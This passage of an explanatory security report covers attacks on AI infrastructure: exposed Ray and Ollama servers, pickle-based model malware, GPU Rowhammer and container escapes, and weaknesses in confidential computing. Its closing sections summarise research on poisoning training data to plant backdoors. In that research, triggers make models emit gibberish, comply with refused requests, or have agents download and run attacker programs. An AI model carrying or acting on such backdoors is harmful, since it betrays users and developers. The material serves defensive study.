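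Another flaw in Ray weakened the case for relying on a trusted network. Before version 2.52, Ray did not properly protect its job interface from requests sent through a web browser. If a developer inside the private network opened a harmful web page, the browser could pass commands to Ray from behind the firewall. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed in August 2026 that attackers were exploiting this flaw, as Paganini (2026) reported in *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw*. Upgrading fixes it, but a company first has to know where it runs Ray. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) notes that developers often install Ray as one Python package among many, so it may not appear in a company's list of applications.

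### One unsafe shortcut, copied between inference servers

Ray's developers deliberately left out a login. Oligo found that developers of several inference servers had copied a programming error from one project to the next.

An inference server often consists of several processes, sometimes on different machines, that exchange messages. In 2024 Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack unpacked such messages with pickle, a standard Python tool for storing and sending data. A pickle message can contain code that runs when the receiver unpacks it. Llama Stack accepted these messages over a network connection with no login, so anyone who could reach the connection could take control of the server. Meta switched to a safer message format that October.

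Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server, and named the pattern ShadowMQ. A comment in the affected SGLang file names vLLM as its source, and Modular had borrowed from both. Oligo disclosed the flaws in vLLM and TensorRT-LLM in May 2025. The vLLM project switched its default to a newer engine without the flaw, Nvidia added a check that the sender of each message holds a secret key, and Modular changed the message format in June. When The Hacker News (2025) covered the findings in November, SGLang had only incomplete fixes and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable.

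Copied code is harder to repair than a shared library. If five projects use the same library, its maintainers can fix it once and each project can install the new version. If the projects have copied the code, each has to learn about the flaw and repair its own copy, and users of SGLang cannot tell from a warning about vLLM that they have the same problem. Oligo blames the speed of open-source AI development, where performance counts most and projects routinely borrow code from each other. It also says that the documentation rarely includes a warning about the unsafe function, and that AI coding assistants tend to repeat common examples whether or not they are safe.

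Oligo demonstrated takeovers of the Nvidia and Modular servers but described no real attack that used ShadowMQ. It also found thousands of open connections that used the same messaging software, ZeroMQ, but identified only some of them as belonging to working inference servers. Many other kinds of program use ZeroMQ, so the total is a poor measure of how many AI servers were exposed.

### How quickly attackers arrive

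Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, set up a decoy that imitated badly configured AI systems to see what happens to an open server. Both work for Pillar Security, which sells tools for finding such systems. The decoy recorded about 35,000 attack sessions over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. Cohen and Fogel report an average of 972 a day, which fits 36 days better than 40, but attacks were clearly frequent either way.

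Cohen and Fogel use the name Bizarre Bazaar for only one of the operations they saw, which tested open model servers and resold access to them. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign, and they found no confirmed link between the two. That campaign searched for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools and data. An MCP server may be able to read files, query a database or run commands. The standard does not require a login, according to Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, because developers generally run these servers on their own machines or inside a trusted network. Anyscale made the same assumption about where Ray would run.

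The 35,000 sessions could have come from far fewer attackers, since a single automated program can produce thousands of sessions, and one decoy cannot show how often an average server is attacked. The Bizarre Bazaar operation tried to use the decoy an average of two to eight hours after public scans. Cohen and Fogel conclude that the operators either read the results of public scanning services or run scanners of their own. If an engineer opens a server for a day's experiment and closes it in the evening, attackers may already have tried to use it.

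Attackers use real open systems as well as decoys. The ShadowRay victims were real companies, and an open endpoint at a customer of the cloud company Modal played a part in the July 2026 breach of the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

### Keeping strangers out

The simplest remedy is to keep the server off the public internet. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine unless the owner changes a setting. Suppose an engineer at the appliance company runs a test model on an office computer and wants to use it from home. Changing that setting makes Ollama accept connections from the whole network and, if no firewall blocks them, from the whole internet. A virtual private network (VPN) would give the engineer the same access by connecting the laptop to the office network through an encrypted link.

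Another option is a reverse proxy, a program that checks credentials before passing requests on. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* adds that the model's own interface must be reachable only through the proxy. Otherwise a stranger can bypass the chat page's login and send requests directly to the model.

Software makers could also require a login by default. Ollama's developers have declined to add one since users first asked in October 2023, and in 2024 they rejected working code from a volunteer. They prefer to focus on running models and leave logins to a proxy. LeakIX calls this negligence, which seems too harsh because the default setting is safe. But LeakIX is right that most people who run Ollama will never set up a proxy, and that without a login, anyone who can reach the program will be able to reach every future flaw in it. Roughly 1,000 of the servers LeakIX found were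 running versions with a known flaw that allows a complete takeover.

LeakIX compares Ollama with the databases Redis and MongoDB, which also once left security to the user. In January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms, and MongoDB later changed its defaults. Redis added a mode in 2016 that refuses outside connections until the owner allows them. A similar mode in Ollama would not inconvenience people who use it on a single computer.

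Segmentation limits the damage if an intruder gets in. The owner divides the network into zones and blocks all traffic between them except the connections the work requires. The appliance company's inference servers, for example, need to receive prompts and return replies, but they don't need to contact the payroll system. Rules for outgoing traffic matter as much. The ShadowRay intruders had to download their mining software and connect to a mining service, and restricting the cluster to a short list of approved sites would have blocked both.

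Segmentation would not have stopped the attackers from spreading within a cluster, because Ray's machines have to communicate to share work. Running separate clusters for projects of different sensitivity helps, as does giving each job only the credentials it needs, so that an experiment's settings don't contain a production database password.

All of these measures slow research. Researchers constantly download new datasets, models and software packages, so a short list of approved sites interrupts their work until someone extends it. Under Ray's new rules, every machine in a cluster and every user's computer needs the same token, and a machine without it cannot join. Monitoring tools also need the token, according to the Ray documentation. A researcher with a deadline can avoid the trouble by switching the login off. The person who opens a port also benefits immediately, while a break-in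 usually harms someone else.

For this reason, it makes sense to build the controls into the platform instead of asking each research team to add them. For example, Red Hat's system for running AI work, OpenShift AI 3.0, by default isolates Ray clusters on the network, requires logins and enforces access rules.

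## Shared graphics processors and weak isolation between customers

Logins and firewalls keep outsiders off a server, but a cloud company has to run its customers' programs. If two customers' programs run on one machine, the company must stop each from reading or changing the other's data. The appliance company's model might share a GPU with a program from an unfamiliar business.

Machines like NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a general-purpose processor with a GPU, are so expensive that users who may not trust each other often share them (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026, *PAGE404*). Sharing also lets the provider sell capacity that one customer leaves idle. A support assistant that answers a few questions a minute, for example, would leave most of a GPU unused.

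### What keeps customers apart

Many AI clouds separate customers with containers, which share the host machine's kernel. A program that escapes its container reaches the host and may gain control of every other container on it. A virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer, is a stronger barrier because it has its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor divides the hardware among the virtual machines, so an attacker who takes over one kernel still has to defeat the hypervisor to reach another customer.

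GPUs also have their own memory protection, which *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes for NVIDIA's cards. Each program uses its own memory addresses, and the GPU looks up each address in a page table to find the physical location of the data. Normally a program can't reach another program's data because its page table has no entry for that data. The GPU's driver, which runs on the host with full privileges, writes these tables and keeps them in GPU memory. A unit on the host, the IOMMU, limits which parts of the host's main memory the GPU can access.

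Page tables do not erase old data, so a new program may receive memory that still holds the previous program's results. LeftoverLocals, a flaw made public in 2024, let one program read data that another had left behind. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) cites research in which leftover data revealed images and model outputs.

Customers can share a GPU by taking turns, often in slices of a quarter of a second, while every customer's data stays in its memory. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature instead divides a GPU into partitions, each with its own share of the memory.

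### The flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit

When a container starts, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit runs a helper program on the host that makes the GPU and its drivers available inside the container. The helper has high privileges because it has to change the container's setup from outside.

In July 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described a flaw in this step, CVE-2025-23266. The helper accepted settings from the container image, the package of files from which a container starts. Customers supply their own images, so a malicious customer could use those settings to run code with the helper's privileges. Wiz's test container gained root access, or full control, over its host.

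Root access to the host exposes other customers because their containers run on it too. An attacker could read or alter their data and copy their models, even if those customers had configured everything correctly. Wiz demonstrated the escape on a host but did not report using it against a cloud company. A few months earlier, Wiz had reached customer data at the AI hosting services Replicate and DigitalOcean through similar flaws.

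The flaw received a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025), the score is based on an attacker needing only an ordinary user's privileges and no action by the victim, and on the damage spreading beyond the faulty component. In the flaw's entry in MITRE's public list of known flaws (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted on 18 July that it knew of no exploitation.

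Wiz reported the flaw in May at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes it, and owners who could not upgrade immediately could switch off the faulty helper. Another NVIDIA program, the GPU Operator, installs the toolkit on clusters. Wiz lists version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator as affected, but Positive Technologies lists it as fixed, so owners with that version should check which toolkit version it installed.

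A firewall would have done little to stop this attack, because it arrives inside a container that the provider has agreed to run. The toolkit had a similar flaw, CVE-2024-0132, the year before. Wiz concludes that providers should add at least one strong barrier, such as virtual machines, rather than rely on containers alone. If each customer's containers had run in a separate virtual machine, an escape would have reached only that customer's virtual machine.

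### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Virtual machines and page tables both depend on memory keeping the values that programs write to it. Rowhammer, an attack known since 2014, changes those values. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. If a program reads one row repeatedly and rapidly enough, charge can leak in the neighbouring rows, and a 0 may become a 1 or the reverse. The page table can't block this because the program never accesses the neighbouring rows directly.

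Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits in a separate graphics card's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows. They used NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, which some cloud companies also rent out. The memory refreshes its charges many times a second, and a built-in defence adds extra refreshes for rows next to heavily used ones. The researchers needed at least 12,300 reads of a row between refreshes to flip a bit. They reached this rate by running many threads in parallel, and evaded the defence by reading more rows than it could track.

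They searched four banks, which are sections of the memory, for about 30 hours each and found eight flips. The card has roughly 200 to 400 banks, so they searched only a small part of its memory. The same method produced no flips on an A100, a server card that uses a different kind of memory (HBM), or on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU.

The researchers then used the flips against a neighbour who took turns using the same card. Their program caused the neighbour's model to be stored in memory with a known weak cell. They tested five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights, and in the worst case ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.02%. These models choose among 1,000 categories, so random guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time. Only two of the four flips they tried did this kind of damage, and the other two barely changed the accuracy.

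### Why one wrong bit can ruin a model

The difference lies in which part of a weight changes. A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction m. Its value is normally:

± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, the fraction is 0 and the exponent is 14 (01110 in binary), because 2^(14 − 15) = 0.5. Flipping the first of these five bits gives 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768, which is 65,536 times its original value. The two harmless flips were in the fraction, where flipping the lowest bit would have changed the weight only from 0.5 to about 0.5005.

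Most weights in a trained network are small, so their top exponent bit is 0 and flipping it makes them larger. The flip does even more damage to a weight between 1 and 2 than to 0.5, because the exponent becomes 31, which the format reserves for infinity and for results that are not numbers.

A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a unit has 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and weights between −0.5 and 0.5. The sum must be between −500 and 500. If one weight changes from 0.5 to 32,768, the sum will be above 32,000 whatever the other 999 weights are. The unit passes this number to the next layer, where it outweighs the other inputs in the same way. Image models also reuse each weight across the whole picture, so the error appears everywhere. By the last layer, the error is far larger than the signals that distinguish a cat from a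 truck.

A flip in a very small weight does less harm, since 0.001 grows only to about 65. This may be why the researchers sometimes needed several attempts, each hitting a different weight. On average, the models lost 20% of their accuracy after two attempts and more than 99% after eight. None of the flips fell on the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so models with 32-bit weights escaped serious damage, though the researchers expect a longer search to find suitable flips.

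Unlike tampering with stored weights, a bit flip in GPU memory leaves the model's file intact, so checking the file's hash would not detect it. Reloading the model would repair the weight until the attacker struck again. An owner would quickly notice a model that was nearly always wrong, but more carefully chosen flips can be subtler. Lin, Yan and colleagues cite research that used such flips to make a language model answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

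### Error correction and the attacks of 2026

NVIDIA's remedy for GPUHammer was error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data. On these cards, it can repair one wrong bit in a small block and detect two. All eight flips were single errors, so ECC would have repaired them. In the researchers' tests on the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. *GPUBreach*, by Lin and colleagues, reports that two cloud companies rented out such cards with ECC off by default.

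In 2025, the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* reported the team's warning that attacks causing more bit flips might overwhelm error-correcting code (ECC). Several groups then found stronger attacks. The table shows the number of bit flips on an A6000 GPU with ECC off, taken from the comparison in *GPUThor*.

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte | Most serious result |
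|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Image models reduced to guessing |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host with ECC on |

GPUBreach flips bits in the GPU's page tables instead of a model's weights. A changed entry can give a program access to other programs' memory, and the researchers extended this access to the whole GPU. They read a language model's weights and stole cryptographic keys. They also altered a single instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of models using it from as much as 80% to zero.

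From there they took over the host by corrupting data that the GPU's driver trusts. The IOMMU did not prevent this, because the GPU is allowed to write that data. Any program with access to a vulnerable card might therefore take over the machine, even if no other customer uses it. A company that runs untrusted code on its own workstation has the same problem as a cloud provider.

*GPUThor*, published in August 2026, showed that ECC could fail too. With ECC on, the researchers caused about one error an hour that the A6000 could detect but not repair. Each such error stops every program on the card until a reset, which can take 20 minutes on a cloud machine. The researchers calculated that an attacker could keep a machine out of service for about 5.5 hours a day.

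They also found one triple error that ECC changed to a wrong value without warning, and used it to gain root access to the host even with the IOMMU on. A second method used the short delay between the detection of an error and the card's shutdown, but it worked only with the IOMMU off. Both attacks required about four days of preparation on the card.

The researchers could test the takeover with ECC enabled only on their own A6000. They rented the other three models of card from a cloud provider that gave them no way to turn ECC on, so its customers could not follow NVIDIA's advice to use ECC against Rowhammer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly reported that the takeover worked on all four models with ECC on.

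OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for research, reports that NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together. It advises that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route to the host. "Block" seems too strong after the triple-error result, but "limit" is fair because the researchers found only one such error in four banks with ECC on. A driver update cannot fully fix the problem because the weakness is in the memory chips.

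*GPUThor* (Root, 2026), an article for the security company Kaspersky, calls the attack "largely theoretical". The researchers reported no real victims and found no flips on the HBM cards they tried, and large AI data centres mostly use HBM. But in just over a year the attacks progressed from eight flips to control of a host with ECC on, and The Next Web reported that the team planned to release its code on 15 November 2026. For a provider with GDDR6 cards, the safest course is not to share a card between customers who have no reason to trust each other.

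### What a neighbour can learn from delays

MIG makes sharing a server card safer. Lin and colleagues explain in *GPUHammer* that it gives each customer separate sections of the memory, so one customer's reads can't flip another's bits. But the partitions still share some hardware, and those serving different containers also share a driver. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh found that information leaks through both.

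The GH200 counts how often its GPU uses data in the CPU's memory and moves frequently used data closer to the GPU. All partitions share these counters, and the driver handles the moves for all of them. When one customer's program is busy, another's data moves later or not at all. An observer who measures these delays gains a side channel, a way to infer information from how a system behaves without reading its data.

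Nazaraliyev and colleagues used such delays to tell which of several language models a neighbour was running, with about 90% accuracy. They could also estimate the length of the text the model was processing, with an average error of 4.6 tokens, but they could not read it. In the dishwasher example, the company's neighbour might discover which model the company used and that a customer had asked a long question.

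NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider the leak a security issue because it is coarse and customers who distrust each other don't share NVLink, the fast connection between processors. The researchers reply that their attack does not require a shared NVLink. The leak is coarse, as NVIDIA says, and most companies can probably tolerate it, but colluding programs in two partitions could secretly communicate at about 8,500 bits per second, enough to pass a stolen password in a fraction of a second.

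### Confidential computing

Containers, virtual machines and partitions protect customers from each other, but not from the cloud company. Whoever controls the host can normally read everything in its memory. Encryption at rest does not prevent this, because the server has to decrypt the weights and the prompt before the model can use them.

Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a version that combines Intel and NVIDIA hardware. The Intel processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host never has, and detects attempts to change the contents. NVIDIA's hardware extends this protection to the GPU, encrypting the connections between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs.

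The hardware also provides attestation, a signed record of the software it loaded at launch. The manufacturer certifies the signing key. The appliance company could keep its weights encrypted and release the decryption key only after checking that the record matched the inference software it expected. Attestation can't show that the software is free of flaws. An assistant with access to every customer's orders could still reveal them to the wrong person.

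Asad and Grunseid measured how much the protection slows NVIDIA's B200 cards. Well-configured inference lost about 1% to 3% of its speed, poorly configured software lost 30% to 40%, and training on eight GPUs lost 10% to 13%. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure, and they did not test how secure the protection is. But their measurements are fairly convincing because they ran the same machine with the protection on and off.

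This protection also blocks GPUHammer's attack on a neighbour, because it assigns whole GPUs to a single virtual machine. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) explains that with NVIDIA's previous generation, one customer had to be given all the connected GPUs in a machine. With the newer B300, they can be divided into groups of one, two, four or eight. The host still starts the virtual machines and assigns the devices, so the cloud company can cut off a customer even if it can't read the customer's data.

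### Physical attacks and stolen keys

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with access to the inside of a server could defeat this protection cheaply. They used interposers, small circuit boards that sit between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven announced the Battering RAM attack, which used a module costing less than 50 euros. Battering RAM and a related attack, WireTap, worked only on older DDR4 memory. In October, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix extended the approach to newer DDR5 memory with an attack called TEE.fail. Their equipment cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

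TEE.fail exploits the fact that Intel and AMD memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. An observer cannot decrypt this text directly but can recognise repeated values and gradually build a dictionary of what they mean. The attack recovered secret keys this way, including attestation keys from fully updated machines.

An attacker with a stolen attestation key can sign a false record that a machine is protected. GPU attestation also had a weakness of its own. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, NVIDIA's attestation reports did not identify which virtual machine a GPU belonged to, so the researchers could present a valid report from one GPU while running the customer's model on an unprotected one. The customer's check would succeed, and the operator could read every prompt.

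Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail requires control of the operating system's kernel as well as physical access to the hardware. Another customer would find it very hard to get both, but a dishonest cloud company already has them. Confidential computing therefore remains a useful barrier between customers, but it is weaker against the operator, even though it was supposed to remove the need to trust the operator.

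Intel (2025) considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope, and SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations. A chipmaker can reasonably set this limit, since anyone who can open a server has many ways to attack it. The limit is less reassuring for customers who chose confidential computing to avoid relying on the operator's physical security and staff. They cannot tell from the attestation record who has physical access to the machine.

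Some attacks need no physical access. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports five flaws in Intel's protection, one of which let a malicious host take full control of a protected virtual machine. Intel released a fix before the findings were published in February 2026, and customers can use attestation to check whether a machine has the update. Attestation is reliable only if the secrets behind its keys stay protected. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

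## Model files: hidden code, tampering and theft

Attestation can show that a server loaded the expected software, but a model file may already be harmful when it arrives. The appliance company in the running example built its assistant on a model from a public hub, a website where people share models. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest hub. A file from a hub may contain code that attacks the computer, or weights that someone has tampered with. Once the company has trained its own version, others may want to steal that file too.

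### Why loading a model can run a program

Pickle, the Python tool behind the ShadowMQ flaws in inference servers, is also a common way to store models. In memory, a trained model is a collection of Python objects, mainly arrays of weights and the settings for how they fit together. Pickle saves these objects as a list of instructions for rebuilding them. When a user loads the file, a small interpreter inside Python runs the instructions in order. One instruction imports a Python function by name, others supply its inputs, and another calls it and keeps the result. In a legitimate file, the function might build an array from stored numbers.

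This is a weakness because whoever wrote the file chose the function, which can be almost any function available to Python, including one that starts other programs. The interpreter calls it while loading the file, before the user has asked the model anything, and the code runs with the same rights as the program that loaded it. On an engineer's laptop, those rights may include access to the company's cloud credentials.

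*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that warnings about this danger go back to 2011. Pickle remains popular because it can save nearly any Python object, and PyTorch, the main framework for building models, relies on it. The paper found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle file in March 2025. Repositories that offered models only as pickle files together had more than 400 million downloads a month.

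### Malicious models on public hubs

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Their tool, ModelShield, loads and runs each model in isolation and records actions such as opening files or connecting to the internet. They confirmed 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face.

Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. They point out that security researchers, as well as attackers, often target Hugging Face, so many of the other 39 may have been tests. One of the two real cases posed as a version of the language model Qwen2, but its weights file was 10.2 kilobytes instead of the expected 300 megabytes or so. Loading the file opened a connection to the attacker's machine, through which the attacker could send commands to the victim's computer. The model had 108 downloads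 in three days, and none of the hub's scanners caught it. The other real case collected information about the computer and sent it over the internet.

Most scanners read a file without running it and look for functions listed as dangerous. Ali and Case compared ModelShield with four of these scanners on their own 41 models and on an older collection from Kellas and colleagues. The older collection contains 252 harmless files and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for testing.

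| Tool | Caught, of the 41 from the 2026 scan | Caught, of the 84 in the older collection | False alarms, of 252 harmless files |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 82 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 (100%) | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield's perfect score in the first column means little, because Ali and Case used it to find the 41 malicious models. As a check, they ran the other four tools on 10,000 models and inspected every flagged file by hand. Those tools flagged 565 files between them, but only 8 were malicious, and ModelShield had caught 5 of those. If it caught the same share across the whole scan, there would have been about 66 malicious models, though eight files are too few for a reliable estimate.

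The other 557 files were harmless, so nearly 99% of the warnings were false. An engineer who sees that many false warnings will probably start to ignore them. A detection rate is also hard to interpret without knowing the test set. Fickling caught 80% of the models from the 2026 scan but almost none in the older collection, where it could not read PyTorch's archives and crashed on some instructions.

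Attackers can get past a scanner that checks for a list of dangerous functions by using an unlisted function with the same effect. They can also pack the file in a way that the model's software can open but the scanner cannot. Ali and Case tried 29 published variants of these tricks, and ModelShield was the only scanner they tested that caught them all. It is slower than PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, taking a median of 12.3 seconds per model compared with 0.07 seconds.

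Running a model to check it can also miss malicious code. ModelShield missed 37 of the 84 files in the older collection. Of these, 23 ran without doing anything malicious (16 only printed text), so missing them matters little. But others failed to run because the test machine lacked a software package or because the code was written for Windows. An attacker could also write code that waits for a certain date or input. Ali and Case therefore recommend using both kinds of scanner.

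Further scanning of Hugging Face until 19 August found 105 more malicious models among 224,164, including two more cases of real malware. One of these had 126 downloads when ModelShield detected it, within an hour of its upload. An unknown model is unlikely to attract that many people in an hour, so many of the downloads were probably automatic.

### What safetensors removes

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file holds a description of each array, followed by the numbers in the arrays. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so the loading program only has to copy numbers into memory. Kellas and colleagues report that independent security audits have supported its reputation for safety.

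If the appliance company accepts only safetensors files, it avoids the problem with pickle. But it has to check which file its software loads, because publishers often leave the old pickle version in the same repository. PyTorch restricts pickle instead. Since version 2.6, its default loader has accepted only functions on a short approved list. Of the 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined, 15.4% had at least one model that this loader would refuse. Some libraries turn the restriction off so that their models will load.

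Safetensors protects only the weights file. A model also comes with settings, and sometimes with Python code that defines its structure. In November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model whose settings pointed to a program that steals credentials. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), anyone who loaded the model and let it run its own code would have started the program before any weights loaded. An AI agent had built the model and triggered the program on its own machine, which published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later the same account uploaded another model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

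Datasets can also run code, as in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, and so can the Python packages that load a model.

GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers, does not use pickle either. Düzgün found five malicious models on Hugging Face, with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely at the end of GGUF files. The attacker later changed the chat template, a pattern that the software applies to every prompt, so that the model would print a command for unpacking the program. The attack works only if a person, or a coding agent with permission to run commands, runs that command. The download count doesn't show that anyone ran the hidden program, although Düzgün's title refers to "2400+ Victims".

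### Backdoors and the 250-document experiment

A model file with no hidden code can still contain a backdoor, put there by the publisher or by an intruder who swapped the file. A code scanner would miss it because the backdoor is a pattern across many of the model's weights, which are just numbers. The model answers normally until the trigger appears in its input.

An attacker may not need access to the model file. Developers take much of their training text from the public web, so an attacker can publish poisoned pages and wait for a developer to collect them. Earlier experiments usually measured poisoned text as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. At that share, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens to poison a model trained on 260 billion, which sounds impractical.

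*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reports a test of whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random and ran every combination three times, which gave 72 models.

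The researchers chose a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after the trigger. This is easy to measure in a model that has only been trained to continue text and does not yet follow instructions. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

The measure was perplexity, which shows how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gave the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is:

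exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

If every token had a probability of 1/50, for example, the perplexity would be 50, as if the model chose each token from 50 equally likely ones. Souly and colleagues compared texts that the models wrote with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 by the end of training at every model size. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack still worked on the largest model, even though it had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

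Part of the explanation may be that larger models need fewer examples to learn, as Souly and colleagues point out. Another likely reason is that the trigger hardly ever appears in clean text, so adding more clean documents does little to teach the model a different response to it.

The pattern also held for other behaviours. When Souly and colleagues continued training a public model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which already followed instructions, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

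However, the experiment does not show that 250 web pages could sabotage a commercial chatbot. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. The largest model was small by leading developers' standards. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Most importantly, Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Anthropic limits the result to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

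### Does the backdoor survive?

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour after post-training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, poisoned only the pretraining stage, and then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a program from the attacker.

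With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the backdoor survived all the post-training in the largest model. When the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, the agent produced the harmful command in about half of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. A rare string of characters was a much weaker trigger, working within 32 attempts for 10.5% of requests. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, so a developer who checked only their abilities would not have noticed the backdoor.

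The attack's success depended heavily on the style of the poisoned documents. Example conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger had little effect, working for only 3.2% of requests with the file-path trigger. Documents that described the trigger and the command as ordinary facts, for instance in a note about a software update, produced the 92.7% success rate. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training overwrites a learned pattern of replies more easily than something the model treats as true. Documents written as fact are also harder to filter out because they look like normal technical writing.

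But 250 documents had no effect in any of the five runs that used that number. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model responded to the rare trigger in 1.4% of requests. These were single runs, and results with 2,500 documents varied widely between runs.

The two studies' document counts are not directly comparable because the documents differed in length. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens in the 2025 study, but only about 200 in the study by Hu and colleagues, calculated from their totals. Their 2,500 documents therefore contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 documents of the earlier study. A similar amount of text made every model produce gibberish in the 2025 study, but in the newer study it had only a faint effect on an agent after post-training. The figure of 250 documents seems to apply to an easy behaviour measured early, not to poisoning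 in general. The newer study is also not fully independent of the earlier one, because Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) also complicates the idea that only the number of poisoned documents matters. The researchers had one model write short answers to general questions while secretly favouring a person, country or religion. They removed every answer that mentioned the favourite and fine-tuned other models on the rest, but those models still picked up the preference. The share of poisoned data determined success. At 40% poisoned, a set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000. The preference had no trigger, so clean examples of ordinary answers probably counteracted it directly.

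It is also unclear whether larger models are more at risk. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the attack became stronger as models got larger. By contrast, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which studied poison planted in public online discussions, found that post-training removed more of the effect in larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of its learned bias, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. That study measured only a mild preference for one answer over another, and all its models were far smaller than commercial ones. Neither result can safely be assumed to hold for models hundreds of times larger.

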